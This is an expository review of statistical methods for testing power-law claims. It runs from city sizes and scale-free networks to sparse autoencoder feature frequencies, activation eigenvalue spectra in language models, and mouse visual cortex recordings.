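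Malevergne and colleagues applied this test to a dispute about US cities. One economist had concluded from the 2000 census that all city sizes follow a log-normal, and another had concluded that the largest cities follow a power law. The test did not reject a power law for the 1,000 or so largest cities, with a tail exponent α of about 2.4, but rejected it once they included many smaller ones. Clauset and colleagues had found the ordinary likelihood ratio inconclusive for the 580 largest cities (p = 0.93).

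Malevergne and colleagues treat this as settling the question in favor of the power law, but the test shows only that any curvature among the largest cities is too small to detect. They also show that samples from a log-normal with σ = 1.25, the estimate for all cities, look very different from the real tail. This rules out that log-normal, but not a wider one fitted to the largest cities alone.

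When statistical tests are inconclusive, Clauset and colleagues and Alstott and colleagues both recommend considering how the data arose. Knowing that growth is proportional to size, however, is not enough to choose between a power law and a log-normal. If a city's population is multiplied by a random factor g each year, its logarithm is a sum of random terms, and city sizes approach a log-normal that widens over time. But if cities would tend to shrink under this process and a yearly inflow of people keeps them from vanishing, their sizes settle into a distribution with a power-law tail, however small the inflow. The exponent of the survival function, α − 1, is the positive number k for which the average of g^k equals 1. For example, if cities grow or shrink by half with equal probability, the average of g is 1, so k = 1 and α = 2.

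### Results for 24 data sets

Clauset and colleagues applied the full procedure to 24 data sets that others had suggested might follow power laws. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test in 17 of them. They then compared it with several rivals and rated the overall support. Six of the data sets show the range of outcomes:

| Data | Goodness-of-fit p | Against log-normal: z (p) | Against cut-off form: R (p) | Support for power law |
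|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* | 0.49 | 0.40 (0.69) | −0.90 (0.18) | Good |
| US city populations | 0.76 | −0.09 (0.93) | −0.12 (0.62) | Moderate |
| Telephone calls received | 0.63 | −2.03 (0.04) | −30.2 (0.00) | With cut-off |
| Solar flare intensity | 1.00 | −0.80 (0.42) | −4.52 (0.00) | With cut-off |
| California earthquakes | 0.00 | −7.14 (0.00) | −24.4 (0.00) | With cut-off |
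| Sizes of web requests | 0.00 | 1.77 (0.08) | 0.00 (1.00) | None |

Only the word frequencies were rated "good". Ten data sets were rated "moderate", which means that the power law fits but other distributions are also plausible. A power law with a cut-off was the better fit for another ten, and there was no support for a power law in the other three. The comparison is necessary even when the power law fits well. The solar flare data had the highest possible goodness-of-fit p-value, but the cut-off form still fitted significantly better.

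The tests excluded the exponential in 21 of the 24 cases, so there was good evidence that most of these distributions are heavy-tailed. The power law fitted significantly better than the log-normal for only one data set, the sizes of web requests, and significantly worse for five. The other 18 comparisons with the log-normal were inconclusive.

Even the "good" rating for word frequencies overstates the evidence. Clauset and colleagues write that none of the alternatives carries any weight, but their comparison with the log-normal has a p-value of 0.69, which is inconclusive by their own rule. Alstott and colleagues compared the same two distributions on words from the same novel and got a p-value of 0.43.

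Very large samples can show clearly which distribution fits better. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) reports eleven comparisons on the tails of Bitcoin data. All favored the log-normal over the power law, with p-values below 10^(−10), and R ranged from about −15 in the smallest sample to about −22,000 in the largest. The goodness-of-fit test had too little data to reject the power law in the smallest sample, but the likelihood ratio still favored the log-normal.

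The result can also change with the data and the method. In *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*, Corral and González (2018) tested whether a log-normal improves on a power-law tail for several natural hazards. They found that it does for wildfires and sinkholes, but not for California earthquakes, for which they support a power law with no upper cut-off. Clauset and colleagues had rejected the power law for their own set of California earthquakes.

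### A better fit that is still a bad fit

A power law can fit data better than the alternatives and still fit badly. The clearest example is the sizes of web requests. A power law fit them significantly better than an exponential, log-normal or stretched exponential distribution, and adding a cut-off did not improve the fit, but the goodness-of-fit p-value was 0.00.

These results are compatible because R measures only which of two models is closer to the true distribution. Suppose a power law's average log-likelihood per observation is 0.02 below the true distribution's, and an exponential's is 0.05 below. With 10,000 observations, R would be about 300 in favor of the power law. The true distribution's total log-likelihood would be about 200 higher than the power law's, but the analyst would not see this unless the true distribution was among the candidates. For the same reason, the Bitcoin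 comparisons show that the log-normal fits better than the power law, but they do not by themselves support the study's conclusion that the log-normal is the right family.

Alstott and colleagues nevertheless consider comparisons more useful than goodness-of-fit tests. They argue that real data always contain some noise and imperfection, so any simple distribution will fail the test with enough observations. For example, with the 6,794 tail observations of web requests, a gap of about one percentage point between the data and the fitted curve is enough to reject the fit. A gap that small may be harmless in a summary of the data, but it could matter in an extrapolation, because the test doesn't show where the misfit lies or whether it grows at larger values. Reporting the size of the gap alongside both p-values lets readers judge its importance.

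### The dispute over scale-free networks

Network science has had a major controversy over how strictly to test for power laws. A network is scale-free if its node degrees follow a power law. Since 1999, many researchers have described scale-free networks as nearly universal, from the internet to protein interactions.

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested this claim on 928 networks. Some networks have more than one list of degrees, for example because links have directions, so they split each network into simple graphs and tested each graph separately. They then sorted the networks into overlapping categories:

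| Category | Requirement | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No rival fits significantly better, in at least half of the graphs | 46% |
| Weakest | The power law passes the goodness-of-fit test, in at least half of the graphs | 29% |
| Weak | As Weakest, with at least 50 tail observations | 19% |
| Strong | As Weak and Super-Weak, with α between 2 and 3 in at least half of the graphs | 10% |
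| Strongest | Strong in at least 90% of the graphs and Super-Weak in at least 95% | 4% |
| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |

The log-normal fitted significantly better than the power law in 48% of cases and significantly worse in 12%, with 40% undecided. AIC-type criteria gave similar results. The procedure slightly favored the power law, because it chose the lower bound to suit that distribution.

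Some of the strictness comes from how the categories are defined. If a network yields three graphs, all with true power-law degrees, and the tests are independent, all three would pass the goodness-of-fit test only 73% of the time. When Broido and Clauset required only one qualifying graph, the share of networks with strong evidence rose to 18%. The results also depend on the mix of networks. Fungal networks made up 28% of the collection, and none was scale-free. Excluding them raises the share in the Super-Weak category from 46% to 65%, but the share in the Strongest category only from 4% to 5%.

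According to Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks*, network scientists mostly accepted the statistics and disagreed about what they meant. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, argue that nobody should expect real networks to follow an exact power law. Even preferential attachment, the standard model in which new nodes tend to link to well-connected ones, produces only an approximate power law. They use a broader definition, in which the survival function is

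P(x) = ℓ(x)·x^(−(α − 1))

where ℓ(x) varies so slowly that ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 for any fixed t as x grows. A constant satisfies this, and so does ln x. The distribution can have any shape at small sizes, as long as it approaches a power law in the limit.

No hypothesis test can determine whether data meet this definition, because any finite sample could come from the part of the distribution that the limit doesn't constrain. Voitalov and colleagues give an example of a network whose nodes attract new links slightly more than in proportion to their degree. The degrees do not follow a power law in the limit, but for certain settings they appear to follow one until the network has about 10^17 nodes.

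They estimate ξ = 1/(α − 1) instead of testing, using three methods that all converge on the true value for any distribution that meets their definition. They call a list of degrees a power law if all three estimates exceed 1/4 (α below 5), and "not power-law" if any estimate is zero or negative. By this standard, 49% of 35 undirected networks have power-law degrees. Of 49 directed networks, 24% have power laws for both incoming and outgoing links, and 82% for at least one.

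Broido and Clauset's exact-form standard accepts a distribution only if its tail is indistinguishable from a pure power law. The standard is less strict than critics suggest, because it ignores irregularities below the tail's lower bound. Its lenient version correctly put simulated preferential-attachment networks with directed links in the top category. But given a large enough sample, the standard would reject a tail with a factor such as ln x, because raising the lower bound does not remove that factor.

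Such a tail passes the limit standard of Voitalov and colleagues, but in practice so do many distributions that are not power laws even in the limit. A log-normal has a true ξ of zero. But if σ is 3, the Hill estimator, one of their three methods, would give about 1.0 from the largest 1% of a huge sample and still about 0.6 from the largest millionth, both far above the threshold of 1/4.

Simulations confirm that the two standards make opposite errors. In *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions*, Sormunen, Leskelä and Saramäki (2024) generated degrees from known distributions, then kept each connection with a fixed probability to simulate observing only part of a network. This changes the distribution mainly at small degrees. The exact-form method wrongly rejected a large share of the true power laws. The limit method recognized them at every level of sampling,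 but it often failed to exclude log-normals and stretched exponentials, even in the complete data. Estimates of the exponent were fairly accurate, so the main difficulty was identifying the type of distribution.

Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, suggests keeping both ideas but calling networks "statistical" scale-free when the term describes finite data and "emergent" scale-free when it describes the limit of infinite size. Theorists need the limit because some of their results hold only there, such as the finding that an epidemic can always spread widely through a scale-free network with α below 3. To show that a real network approaches a power law in that limit, researchers would have to work out how it grows and extrapolate the process. Holme notes that this is, strictly speaking, impossible for a network whose growth nobody has recorded.

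## How much data and how wide a range a claim needs

A power law can pass statistical tests because there are too few observations to reject it. Clauset and colleagues rated the support for a power law "moderate" in ten data sets, nine of which have fewer than 1,000 observations in the tail. Eight of their 24 data sets have more than 1,000 tail observations, and in six of those eight the tests either favored a power law with a cut-off or gave the power law no support.

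A small sample also covers a narrow range of sizes, and over a narrow range many different curves look straight on logarithmic axes.

### The largest value in a sample

Among n tail observations, the expected number at or above a size x is n·P(x), where P is the survival function. The largest observation typically lies near the size at which this number falls to one:

n·(x/x_min)^(−(α − 1)) = 1

Solving for x gives

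typical largest value ≈ x_min · n^(1/(α − 1))

Newman backs up this rough argument with an exact calculation, in which the average maximum grows at the same rate.

The maximum varies a lot from sample to sample. The probability that all n observations lie below x is (1 − P(x))^n, or about e^(−n·P(x)). At α = 2.5, nine samples in ten therefore have a maximum between about half and seven times the typical value. The average maximum is 2.7 times the typical value, because a few samples have a very large maximum. If α is 2 or less, the average maximum is infinite.

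The same formula gives the number of tail observations needed to cover a given range. If r is the ratio of the largest value to the lower bound, then n ≈ r^(α − 1):

| Tail exponent α | One decade (r = 10) | Two decades (r = 100) | Three decades (r = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 3.0 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 3.5 | 320 | 100,000 | 32 million |

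Only tail observations count toward these totals. For example, Clauset and colleagues fitted a power law with α = 3.16 to the citations of 415,229 scientific papers, but only 3,455 papers reached the lower bound of 160 citations. The formula predicts a maximum of about 7,000. The most cited paper had 8,904, so even this large data set covers less than two decades. (For a scaling curve, researchers choose the range by deciding which models to train, so the formula does not apply.)

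### Rules of thumb

A common rule of thumb is that a power-law claim needs a roughly straight line over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. On a survival plot of n tail observations, the vertical axis runs from 1 down to 1/n, so 100 observations are enough to cover two orders of magnitude vertically. Covering the same range horizontally takes 1,000 observations at α = 2.5 and 100,000 at α = 3.5.

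The rule is therefore much stricter for steep power laws. A steep tail may still be a true power law, but it is harder to confirm because most observations fall near the lower bound, where the range is too narrow to show much curvature. A wide log-normal is also nearly straight on a log-log plot over two decades, so meeting the rule does not establish a power law.

The number of observations needed also depends on the aim. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 for estimating α when the lower bound is already known. With 50 observations and α = 2.5, the bias is only about 0.03, but the standard error is still 0.21. To find the lower bound from the data, they needed about 1,000 tail observations in a deliberately difficult test, where the distribution departs only gently from the power law below the bound. Fewer observations would be enough if the break were sharper.

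The range of a small sample also matters, because 100 values from a log-normal or an exponential can pass the goodness-of-fit test for a power law. Clauset and colleagues plotted samples of that size from a power law with α = 2.5, a log-normal with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, and an exponential with λ = 0.125, all starting at 15. All three looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, but the typical largest value is about 320 for the power law, 600 for the log-normal and only 52 for the exponential. A plot that looks straight over only half a decade, as the exponential's does, is therefore hardly evidence of a heavy tail.

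Establishing a power law takes far more data than rejecting one. In *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data*, Virkar and Clauset used simulations to test how many observations are needed to tell a power law from a log-normal. A reliable decision took about 200 observations when the data were log-normal and about 20,000 when they came from a power law. Even 20,000 is enough only if the software restricts the log-normal's parameters, because an unrestricted log-normal can imitate any power law.

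### Checking for an upper limit

Many power laws cannot continue indefinitely. A city cannot have more people than its country, and a wildfire stops when it runs out of fuel. Virkar and Clauset point out that the size of the Earth limits hurricanes, and that storms on Jupiter might follow a power law over a wider range.

Other limits come from instruments or from human rules. *Parameter Estimation for the Truncated Pareto Distribution* (Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska, 2006) gives an example of each. A method of measuring how easily water flows through the ground averages over a region, so it understates the highest values. The human rule is a stock exchange's practice of slowing trading when prices move sharply.

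With an upper limit, the largest observation is often too small for the fitted power law. Readers can check this themselves if a paper reports the lower bound, α, the number of tail observations and the largest value, x_top. The expected number of observations at or above x_top is

m = n·(x_top/x_min)^(−(α − 1))

The probability that a true power law would produce so small a maximum is about e^(−m), which Aban and colleagues use as a p-value. It falls below 0.1 when m exceeds 2.3. Here is the check for five of the data sets that Clauset and colleagues fitted:

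| Data | x_min | α | Tail observations | Typical largest value | Actual largest value | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar flares (counts per second) | 323 | 1.79 | 1,711 | 4.0 million | 231,300 | below 0.001 |
| Telephone calls received | 120 | 2.09 | 102,592 | 4.7 million | 375,746 | below 0.001 |
| Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* | 7 | 1.95 | 2,958 | 32,000 | 14,086 | 0.12 |
| Sizes of web requests (kilobytes) | 36.25 | 2.48 | 6,794 | 14,000 | 10,971 | 0.24 |
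| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 12 | 2.4 | 547 | 1,100 | 2,749 | 0.76 |

The largest solar flare is 17 times smaller than the power law predicts. Uncertainty about α does not explain the gap, because raising α by two standard errors, to 1.83, still gives a typical maximum of 2.5 million. Moore, Yan and Altmann (2022), in *Non-parametric power-law surrogates*, ran a similar check with simulated data. Their p-values were 0.003 or less for the flares and 0.29 or more for the terrorist attacks.

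Yet the flares had a p-value of 1.00 on the goodness-of-fit test. Under the fitted power law, nine or ten flares should have been larger than the largest one observed. That many observations out of 1,711 change the survival function by only about half a percentage point, which is too little to affect the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance noticeably.

By contrast, the web requests pass the check on the maximum but fail the goodness-of-fit test. A log-normal distribution or dependence between observations can also produce a low maximum, so a low maximum does not prove that an upper limit exists.

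### Fitting a truncated power law

If a power law stops abruptly at an upper limit x_max, its density needs a larger constant to make the probabilities between the two bounds add up to one:

p(x) = ((α − 1)/x_min)·(x/x_min)^(−α) / (1 − (x_min/x_max)^(α − 1)), for x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max

This adds one term to the log-likelihood:

ln L = n·ln(α − 1) − n·ln x_min − α·Σ ln(x_i/x_min) − n·ln(1 − (x_min/x_max)^(α − 1))

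Finding the best α requires a numerical search. Letting the limit go to infinity gives the ordinary Hill estimator, as Beirlant, Fraga Alves and colleagues (2014) note.

Ignoring the limit makes α look too large. The ordinary formula calculates α from the average of ln(x_i/x_min), and the limit keeps the largest values out of that average. In large samples, the ordinary formula would give these estimates:

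| True α | Limit at 10 times x_min | Limit at 100 times x_min | Limit at 1,000 times x_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.22 | 1.88 | 1.82 |
| 2.5 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 2.50 |
| 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

The error is worst for shallow power laws, because more of their probability would otherwise lie beyond the limit.

Aban and colleagues fitted the 100 largest daily price changes in Amazon's stock from 1998 to mid-2003. The ordinary formula gives an α of 3.34, while the truncated fit gives 2.68. If the distribution had no upper limit, its variance would be finite with an α of 3.34 and infinite with 2.68. The p-value for the maximum was 0.007, so the ordinary power law describes these data poorly.

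When the analyst does not know the upper limit, maximum likelihood sets it equal to the largest observed value. The fitted model then assigns zero probability to any larger event, which the data do not support.

The reason for the limit also matters for predictions. Aban and colleagues estimated the daily rainfall to expect about once every 20 years in Tombstone, Arizona. The truncated power law gave 65.5 mm and the ordinary one 71.4 mm. An unbounded power law with the exponent from the truncated fit gave 92.8 mm. The 65.5 mm estimate makes sense if daily rainfall has a physical maximum, while the 92.8 mm estimate makes sense if heavier rain falls but the records miss it.

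Some instruments record every value above their cap as the cap itself. The sum of logarithms should still include these capped observations, but n in the numerator of the ordinary formula should be the number of uncapped observations only.

### What binning costs

Some data exist only as counts in ranges, or bins. If h_i observations fall between b_i and b_(i+1), and the lower bound is the bin edge b_min, the log-likelihood is

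ln L = n·(α − 1)·ln b_min + Σ h_i·ln(b_i^(1−α) − b_(i+1)^(1−α))

Coarse bins discard most of the information about the shape of the tail. For example, if α is 2.5 and each bin spans a factor of ten, 1,000 tail observations would split into about 968, 31 and 1, and many curves can match those three counts.

Binning also makes α less precise. If each bin edge is c times the one before, the formula of Virkar and Clauset for the standard error simplifies to

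(c^((α−1)/2) − c^(−(α−1)/2)) / (ln c · √n)

When data are grouped into bins with edges at powers of ten, estimating α as precisely as with exact values takes about 2.5 times as many observations at α = 2.5 and 9.5 times as many at α = 3.5. With edges at powers of two, it takes about 9% more observations at α = 2.5 and 28% more at α = 3.5.

Coarse bins can also hide a bad fit. The exact values of the California earthquake intensities had ruled out a power law. When Virkar and Clauset grouped these values into powers of ten, the power law passed with a p-value of 0.18, the comparison with a power law with a cut-off was inconclusive, and α rose from 1.64 to 1.82. Grouping city populations into powers of two gave nearly the same results as using the exact values.

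### Correcting for dependence

All these sample sizes assume independent observations, and a dependent sample needs to be larger. For the average of a long sequence, the effective sample size is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + 2·Σ ρ_k)

where ρ_k is the correlation between observations k steps apart. If that correlation is 0.9 for neighbors and shrinks by a tenth with each further step, 1,000 observations are worth only about 53 independent ones.

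Gerlach and Altmann found that their more cautious correction, which divides n by the gap between effectively independent observations, worked better in tests of power laws. Because this gap is hard to estimate, they also calculated how large it would have to be for the test not to reject the law. For the Southern California earthquakes, it would have to be about 100 observations, or roughly 20 days. They estimated the actual gap at 791 observations, which leaves only about 75 independent ones. A test on so few observations rarely rejects any law, so passing it is weak evidence for the power law.

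Moore and colleagues build the dependence into the simulated data instead of shrinking the sample. Under a power law, the likelihood of a set of whole numbers depends only on their product, so replacing 3 and 15 with 5 and 9 leaves it the same for every α. The method makes many such swaps to produce a new dataset without estimating α. To preserve some of the dependence, it allows only swaps that keep certain patterns, such as the order of neighboring values by size. In simulations where each value depended on the one before, this method rejected true power laws at about the intended rate of 10%, while the standard test rejected them much more often in long samples.

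Dependence between solar flares may also explain why the largest ones are missing. When the method's simulated data preserved the dependence of each flare on the previous one, Moore and colleagues rarely rejected a power law because the largest observed flare was too small. The check in the table is consistent with this explanation, since the flares would pass if the 1,711 observations were equivalent to fewer than about 410 independent ones. However, the dependence between real flares extended further than in the simulated data, so it remains unclear how much of the shortfall comes from dependence and how much from an upper limit.

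## Power-law claims about activations inside neural networks

Researchers can collect millions of measurements from inside a language model using only a few pages of text. But these measurements depend on one another, and some quantities have only as many values as the network has units. Much of the published evidence for power laws inside networks also comes from straight lines on rank plots, which are weak evidence even when the data are independent.

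### Activation sizes and firing features

An activation is the number that one unit of a network outputs for one token (a word or part of a word). *From Attention to Activation* (2024) measures how extreme activations are by their kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and heavier tails give higher values. But a high kurtosis does not show that activations follow a power law, because a single extreme value can produce it. If one of 768 values is enormous and the rest are close to zero, the kurtosis is about 766.

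Pooling different units can also create a heavy tail. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that single neurons in a Llama model have nearly normal activations when the text concerns a single concept. Suppose every neuron's activations are exactly normal, but 99% of neurons have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1% have a standard deviation of 10. The pooled activations then have a kurtosis of about 77, although no single neuron has a heavy tail.

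Other claims concern how often the features of a sparse autoencoder fire. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained on the activations of one layer of a model. It reconstructs each set of activations from a few features in a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as a topic. A feature fires on a token when the autoencoder gives that feature a nonzero value. If a few features account for most of the firing, researchers can discard many of the others and save computation.

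### The progressive-coding study

Peter and Søgaard wanted to shrink autoencoders in this way. They trained three, with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features, on the second layer of Gemma-2-2b, a Google language model. The autoencoders follow the TopK rule, which keeps the k most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero. The values of k were 64, 128 and 256.

Using 100,000 tokens of new text, they ranked the features by firing frequency and by mean squared activation. They also ranked the eigenvalues of the decoder, the weights that turn features back into activations. They then fitted straight lines to the logarithms of value and rank. The last column converts their exponents with α = 1 + 1/s:

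| Quantity | Slope on rank plot (−s) | R² | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0.868 to 0.887 | 2.00 to 1.83 |
| Mean squared activation | −1.03 to −1.27 | 0.741 to 0.857 | 1.97 to 1.79 |
| Decoder eigenvalues | −0.54 to −0.72 | 0.916 to 0.922 | 2.85 to 2.39 |

Peter and Søgaard call this "strong empirical evidence" for a power law, although they note that the first two quantities follow one only in the middle of the ranking and fall more steeply at the end.

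The firing frequencies cannot follow the fitted power law at the top of the ranking either. Exactly k features fire on each token, so their frequencies must add up to k. For the largest autoencoder, if the slope were −1.00 over all 65,536 ranks, the feature at rank r would fire on a fraction 21.9/r of tokens. The top 21 features would each have to fire on more than 100% of tokens, so the real curve must be flatter there.

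At the other end, the same line predicts that the rarest feature fires about 33 times in the test text, so simple counting error is unlikely to explain the steep drop. The choice of text might explain part of it. If the test text came in passages of 512 tokens, there were only about 195 passages, and a feature for an unusual topic could fire many times in one passage and never in the others.

Peter and Søgaard's practical method does not depend on the power law. They sorted the features by mean squared activation and kept the top ones. The top 16,000 or so features of the largest autoencoder performed better than an ordinary autoencoder trained at that size. The method requires only that some features matter much more than others, which is also true under a log-normal distribution.

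### What R² on a rank plot cannot show

Sorting the values guarantees that a rank plot never rises, so a straight line fits it fairly well whatever the distribution. For a large sample, the R² of a line through the complete log-log rank plot depends only on the type of distribution:

| Distribution | R² |
|---|---|
| Power law, any α | 1.00 |
| Log-normal, any σ | 0.82 |
| Exponential or stretched exponential, any β | 0.61 |
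| Uniform between zero and a maximum | 0.42 |

The value for the log-normal is the same for every σ because σ only stretches the plot vertically, which does not affect R².

The squared activations fit a straight line about as well as log-normal data would (R² of 0.74 to 0.86). The firing frequencies and decoder eigenvalues fit better, but thousands of independent values from a true power law would almost always give an R² above 0.99. Over the full ranking, these results are evidence against a pure power law, but they do not show which distribution would fit better.

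Leaving out the ends of the ranking raises R² without making the power law any more likely. In a log-normal sample of 32,768 values, fitting only ranks 100 to 20,000 raises R² from 0.82 to 0.96. If Peter and Søgaard's R² values refer only to the middle of the ranking, they are even weaker support for a power law.

### How the autoencoder shapes its own frequencies

An earlier result looked stronger. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a Zipf curve to the firing frequencies of publicly released autoencoders. Zipf's law, originally about words, says that frequency is inversely proportional to rank. The version for features is

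frequency ∝ 1/(r + b)^s

where r is the rank and the offset b flattens the top of the curve. For GPT-2, s was about 1.0 and b about 6.8. R² was 0.982 overall and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. If these values refer to logarithms, the middle of the ranking is straighter than a log-normal of that size would be.

Features beyond rank 20,000 fired much less often than the Zipf curve predicts. Ayonrinde treated this as a fault in training, in which rarely used features receive few updates and so become rarer still. The proposed remedy gives extra training to features among the rarest 25% that fire less than 60% as often as predicted. A further variant sets a token quota for every feature directly from the Zipf curve. Finding a Zipf distribution in such an autoencoder would only confirm that the quotas worked.

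Other work has since adopted the assumption. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic dataset for testing autoencoders, uses Zipf frequencies by default and cites Ayonrinde's paper partly to justify this. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) bases a theory on two power laws. The frequency of the true feature at rank i falls as i^(−(1+a)), and the error on each true feature falls as n^(−c) when the autoencoder uses n dictionary entries for it. If a is smaller than c, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the dictionary size, N. If a is larger than c, new entries accumulate on common features, and the number discovered grows only as N^((1+c)/(1+a)).

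The exponent can therefore determine whether a larger dictionary is worth training. Peter and Søgaard's slopes for firing frequency would put a between 0 and 0.2. With c = 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger would discover only about eight times as many features if a were 0.2, but ten times as many if a were really 0.05.

The frequencies of features inside an autoencoder may differ from those of the true features. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether separately trained autoencoders find the same features, describes an experiment on artificial data with known Zipf frequencies. With a Zipf exponent of 2, the autoencoder's capacity for each group of data was proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.256, so it exaggerated the already large differences in frequency.

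The sparsity rule also affects the distribution. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares the highest firing frequency in each of many autoencoders. The median was 0.597 for the TopK rule and at least 0.99 for four others, including ReLU, which keeps every positive value, and JumpReLU, which keeps values above a learned threshold. Peter and Søgaard also trained nested autoencoders, in which the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the input on its own. The mean squared activations of the nested autoencoders formed plateaus, one for each nested size, while those of an ordinary autoencoder trained on the same language model were more even.

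### Power laws in part of a ranking

Other studies report a power law only in the middle of a distribution. Hu and Tang (2026) ranked the probabilities that Llama 3.1 assigns to possible next tokens in *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch*. The top five or so tokens often had far more probability than a power law would give them. Ranks 6 to 100,000 roughly followed a power law, and the probabilities beyond that dropped quickly toward zero. Across more than 100,000 predictions, lines fitted to the 12,825 most probable tokens had an average R² of 0.923 and slopes of around −1.8.

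Hu and Tang used the exponent to design a method for compressing text. They extended the power law to all ranks and predicted that each token would take at least 8.55 bits, but the measured average was 7.12. They attribute part of the gap to the top tokens, which the model often predicts with high confidence. A poor fit does limited harm here, because the exponent affects how much the text shrinks but not whether the method can recover it.

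In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) ranked neurons by their effect on the prediction of rare tokens. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in loss. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the top 1.7% of neurons formed a plateau, the next 10.9% followed a power law, and the effects of the other 87.4% fell off quickly. The power law therefore covers ranks from 1.7% to 12.6% of the way down the list, a factor of about seven, which is less than one decade. Liu and colleagues also chose the boundaries using changes in the slope, so the middle part was likely to look straight whatever the shape of the overall curve.

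They also report Hill estimates, but for the weights of groups of neurons, not for activations. In GPT-2 XL, the estimates were 2.01 and 1.68 for two groups of rare-token neurons and 9.33 for random neurons. Their formula gives the exponent of the survival function, so the corresponding α values are 3.01, 2.68 and 10.33. The lower estimates for the rare-token groups suggest that their eigenvalues are more spread out, but do not show that they follow a power law.

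### Eigenvalues of activations

The covariance matrix of a layer's activations records how each pair of units varies together. Its eigenvalues are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, called principal components. Researchers sort these variances from largest to smallest, and a power-law claim is that the variance at rank j falls as j^(−s).

These exponents have several uses. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) describes power-law eigenvalues as a key ingredient in theories of why loss follows scaling laws. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) estimates from the exponent how much of a layer's width a model uses. When s is 1.5 or more, the top 10% of components hold over 90% of the variance, so most of the width adds little. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) relates measured exponents of about 1.2–1.3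 to the best settings for an optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights. It also reports that the exponent rises with depth and falls during training, so a single value cannot describe a whole network.

The usual tests for power-law distributions do not work well on eigenvalues, because the eigenvalues of a matrix are not independent draws. Neighboring eigenvalues of a random matrix tend to repel each other, so they are spaced more evenly than independent draws would be. They can then lie closer to a fitted curve than independent values drawn from that curve, which makes the goodness-of-fit test too lenient.

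Each layer also has few eigenvalues. A layer with 768 units, as in the smallest GPT-2, has at most 768, however much text the researcher uses. In Virkar and Clauset's simulations, confirming a power law against a log-normal took about 20,000 independent observations, and few layers are that wide. The same limit applies to Peter and Søgaard's decoder eigenvalues. Gemma-2-2b's layers have 2,304 dimensions, so enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 features to 65,536 added no eigenvalues.

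Small samples of text distort the eigenvalues as well. Suppose 4,096 units are independent and all have a variance of 1, so every true eigenvalue equals 1. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, a standard result for random matrices, the eigenvalues estimated from n independent tokens range from about (1 − √(4,096/n))² to (1 + √(4,096/n))². With 100,000 tokens, this range is 0.64 to 1.45. With 10,000, it is 0.13 to 2.69, a twentyfold spread that comes entirely from sampling. The smallest eigenvalues end up too small, which can make the end of a rank plot too steep. The distortion is probably larger in ordinary text, where neighboring tokens share much of their context.

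A few extreme activations can also dominate the top of the spectrum. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined ten language models in which certain units take very large values at a few token positions. In the middle layers, the first principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance. A power law with s = 1 over 4,096 eigenvalues would give that component 11%.

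Removing these values is not always simple. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. An exponent fitted to the whole spectrum can depend heavily on whether the researcher included the first token, so papers need to report that choice.

Massive activations affect autoencoders too. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no close match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. This happens because TopK autoencoders can rebuild the dominant component from many combinations of features. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of feature values, the share of top features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or accuracy. The top of a ranking by importance can therefore depend on the training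 rule and the random start. Gemma-2-2b, the model that Peter and Søgaard used, was one of the least affected, although its first component held 78% of the variance in the middle layer.

### Revised exponents in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have debated the same kind of claim for longer. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in mice looking at natural images. They reported that the variance of the nth principal component falls as 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. In theory, if the variance fell more slowly, similar images could produce very different responses, and if it fell faster, the neurons would carry less information than they could.

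To separate the response to each image from random noise, Stringer and colleagues showed each of about 2,800 images twice and estimated how much of the variance along each component was repeatable. They fitted a line to ranks 11 to 500. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found that this method is biased. Noise tilts the estimated components away from the directions in which the true signal varies most, and the number of images limits how many eigenvalues the method can recover. In simulations based on the mouse data, with a true power law, the method consistently underestimated the exponent.

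Their own method fits a spectrum to unbiased estimates of the average eigenvalue, the average squared eigenvalue and the averages of several higher powers, rather than estimating each eigenvalue separately. No single power law matched these estimates. In all seven recordings, a broken power law fitted better, even after a correction for its extra parameters. Its exponent was about 0.5 for the first ten components and 1.2 for the rest, so neither part had the predicted value of 1.

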